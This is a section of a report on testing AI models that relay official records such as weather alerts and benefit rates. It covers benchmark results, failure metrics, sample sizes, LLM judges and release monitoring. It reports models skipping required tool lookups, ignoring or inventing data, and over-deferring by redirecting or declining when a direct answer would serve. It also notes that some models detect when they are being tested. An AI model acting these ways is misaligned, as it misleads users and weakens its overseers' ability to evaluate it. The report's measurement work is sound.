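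When2Call can't measure over-deferral in the sense that matters here, because a direct answer is never the correct response in that benchmark. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) fills that gap with 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 controls that don't. The tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. When a task needs a tool, the tool returns an invented value that differs from what the model is likely to remember, so the reply shows which value the model used. For example, the model might remember a share price of about $180 while the tool returns $247.83.

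| Model | Used the result properly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented data | Called a tool on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

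Grok had the best result of the 19 models in the main comparison. For most of them, skipping the tool was by far the most common failure, even though their instructions required a call for specific values. This is a good reason for software to force the lookup for official facts. The 70B Llama model called a tool in about 76% of the tasks that needed one and 78% of those that didn't, so its calls apparently had almost nothing to do with need. Soni describes both Llama models as always calling tools, which is not accurate for the 70B model.

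Newer models may fail later, when they combine the information they have retrieved. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark with real MCP servers, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely stopped a task too early, but 20% of GPT-5.5's diagnosed failures and 25% of Claude's came from combining the retrieved information wrongly. A test that checks only whether the assistant called the data feed would miss these failures.

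Neither When2Call nor ToolFailBench uses live official records. One of ToolFailBench's finance tools covers US inflation and unemployment, but it returns invented values. They therefore can't show whether an assistant follows an update, notices that an alert has expired, distinguishes an empty feed from a broken one, or sends the user to a page that works. CitizenQuery-UK covers official facts, but it tests answers from memory.

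### What to measure

| Measure | Cases that count | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hand-offs | Those that need the official record | Replies that compose the fact instead |
| Over-deferral | Those that a direct answer would serve better | Replies that redirect, decline or show a record instead of answering |
| False reassurance | Those with an alert in force | Replies that describe no alert or no danger |
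| False alarm | Those with no alert in force | Replies that describe a danger |
| Field-by-field fidelity | Those where the assistant gives values from a record | Required fields that match the record |
| Age of the data | Those where the assistant uses a record | Time since the software fetched it, and whether the issuer had replaced it |
| Right fact | All of them | Users who end up with the correct answer to their question |

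The tester has to settle the details before running the test, such as whether to include "minor" concerns when counting false alarms. In Fadurudeen's replay, including them changed one version's result from near-perfect to very poor.

An average fidelity score can hide a serious error. A summary of the Northmoor notice with only the deadline wrong would score 83%, with five of six facts correct, but could still make someone miss out on the grant. Testers should report each field separately and require every essential field to match. Ordinary code can do most of this by comparing the values.

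The tester should also report more than the average or median age of the data. If 99 replies use a record from the last minute and one uses a six-day-old fire report, the median age is under a minute. The tester should therefore include the oldest record and say whether it was still current.

The most important measure, and the hardest to test, is whether users end up with the right fact. The tester can check a relay by reading the reply, but a redirect only works if the user follows the link, finds the right line and understands it. The best method is to give ordinary people a question, let them use the assistant, and then ask them for the answer, such as what the deadline is or whether they should leave. Even a few dozen participants would give a rough estimate of how many users never reach the source. Click counts are a weaker substitute because someone can open the right page and read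 the wrong line.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose two assistants each answer 100 test questions. Half need the official record, and half need only an explanation.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 50 that need the record | 30 | 50 |
| Right on the 50 that need an explanation | 50 | 30 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Missed hand-offs | 40% | 0% |
| Over-deferral | 0% | 40% |

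Assistant A writes 20 answers that it should have looked up, and Assistant B sends away 20 people who only needed an explanation. They have the same overall score but need opposite fixes. Telling them to be more careful might help A but would make B worse.

Overall accuracy is even less useful when few questions need the record. If only 100 of 1,000 real questions need it, A is right 96% of the time and B only 64%. An assistant that never handed off would score 90%. Yet with the illustrative weights from the previous section, A's 40 missed hand-offs and B's 360 needless redirects would do about the same amount of harm.

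### How many cases are enough

An assistant can pass every test case and still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate were 1%, its chance of passing *n* cases in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 cases. About 300 cases without a failure are therefore enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. More generally, when there are no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

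| Rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The test cases must match the claim being tested. A claim about false reassurance needs 299 cases with an alert in force, and days without an alert don't count. If the assistant fails a case and the team repairs the assistant, the team needs new cases to test it again, because passing the same 299 is weak evidence once the assistant has been adjusted to fit them.

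Even a rate just under 1% may be too high. If 100,000 people ask about a tsunami warning, nearly 1,000 could be falsely reassured. But ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 alert cases, which few developers could collect quickly. For the most serious warnings, it is more practical to have ordinary code choose and display the record, and to test that code thoroughly.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 cases come from 30 storms, with ten questions about each. If the assistant always got all ten questions about a storm right or all ten wrong, the test would effectively contain 30 observations, and a perfect score would rule out only error rates above about 10%. Real cases usually fall between this extreme and full independence, so the tester should report the number of separate events as well as the number of questions.

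*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much accounting for related questions can change the standard error, which measures how far a score might differ from its true value by chance. The standard error tripled on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages. An alert test with Spanish and Vietnamese versions of each question would need the same adjustment.

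Such errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The usual remedies are to use a formula that accounts for the groups, or to recalculate the result many times, drawing whole groups at random each time. When there are no failures, these methods wrongly give a standard error of zero, so counting each event once is a safer starting point.

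Repeating a question shows how reliable an assistant is on that case. It may pass once and fail the next time, as Grok did within minutes during the Hawaii tsunami warning. However, 300 attempts at one question are still one case. Miller also advises against turning down the setting that makes a model's answers vary just to get steadier scores, because this can change the model's behaviour. The test should use the same setting as the product.

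### Comparing two versions

When a developer changes the assistant, both versions should answer the same cases. The comparison then depends on the cases where they differ. Suppose an old and a new version each answer 300 independent cases:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 266 | 2 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 20 |

The old version fails 32 cases and the new one 22. Their results differ on 14 cases, and the new version does better on 12 of those. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Comparing only the totals, as if they came from two separate tests, would not rule out chance, because equally good versions would show a gap that large about 15% of the time.

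The improvement is probably real, but someone should read the two new failures. If the assistant tells people in both cases that a tornado warning has ended, the developer shouldn't release the new version, no matter how much better its total is. If several cases involve the same event, the comparison also has to account for that grouping, which software such as *evalci* (2026) can do.

### Checking automated labels

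Code can check times, amounts and whether a lookup took place. Judging whether a sentence is reassuring is harder, and people take a long time to read thousands of replies, so testers often use another language model as a judge. They then need to measure how often it is wrong. Fadurudeen's automatic text search, which was much cruder than a model, missed nearly all the false reassurance.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose having people label a small sample first. The tester uses it to estimate the share of real failures that the judge catches, *t*, and the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, *f*. If the true failure rate is *R*, the judge should flag

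*f* + (*t* − *f*) × *R*

of all replies. Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good replies. It would flag 3% of replies from a perfect assistant and 3.77% from one that fails 1% of the time. The tester has to distinguish between those two figures.

The number of human-labelled replies then becomes the main limit. Suppose people labelled 200 good replies and 50 failures, and the judge labelled another 10,000 replies. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, which allows for the uncertainty in *t* and *f*, the assistant would show a failure rate below 1% only if the judge flagged fewer than about 1.8% of the replies. But this judge flags about 3% of good replies, so a perfect assistant would almost certainly fail the test.

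The method suits looser limits better, and Feng and colleagues use a limit of 25% in one of their illustrations. For false reassurance, a judge is more useful for deciding which replies people should read first. They should check every reply it flags and a random sample of the rest. Using several judges helps only partly. ToolFailBench takes a majority vote between a fixed program and two models, but Soni warns that the models may share blind spots.

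### Release tests and monitoring

A developer should set the pass marks before each release. One reasonable standard would allow no false reassurance in 300 independent alert cases, no wrong essential fields in any relay, and over-deferral in at most 5% of the explanation cases. The developer should also hide some cases from the people who adjust the assistant, and regularly replace old recordings with new ones.

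| Change | What could break | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Anything, including behaviour that used to be reliable | The whole test set, several times |
| New instructions | Cases that the change wasn't meant to affect | The whole test set, paired with the old version |
| New feed format | Times, missing values and error handling | Checks on live responses, then new recordings |

Recorded cases can't detect a change in the feed, because the recordings stay in the old format. The US National Weather Service upgraded its interface at 2pm Eastern time on 22 May 2025. Its *Service Change Notice 25-44* (2025) went out at 4.50pm, so developers who relied on it would have had no time to prepare.

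Two of the changes could have caused silent failures. The hourly forecast used to return an error when data were missing, but after the change it returned a success status with null values, so software that redirected users only after an error would have stopped redirecting them. The field for an event's expected end switched from universal time to local time with an offset, so a program that ignored offsets would have read the wrong time.

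A small program could catch such changes by requesting live data every few minutes and checking that each field is present, has the right type and holds a plausible value. It could also query the assistant about places where ordinary code had already found an alert, then compare the reply with that alert. The May 2025 upgrade added recent alert delays to the weather service's public status page, which the program could check too.

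Real use also brings questions that nobody thought to test. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every aim of an evaluation. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, add that tests before release take place in controlled conditions, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. They list how often to monitor as an open question.

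How often official facts need checking depends partly on the issuer's timetable. Alerts need checking every few minutes, while a benefit rate needs checking on the day it is due to change and occasionally in between. The developer should also track how often the assistant looks things up, redirects people and reports a failed lookup. If redirects about weather suddenly double, the feed may have broken. If lookups fall by half after a model update and the mix of questions hasn't changed, the new model is probably answering from memory.
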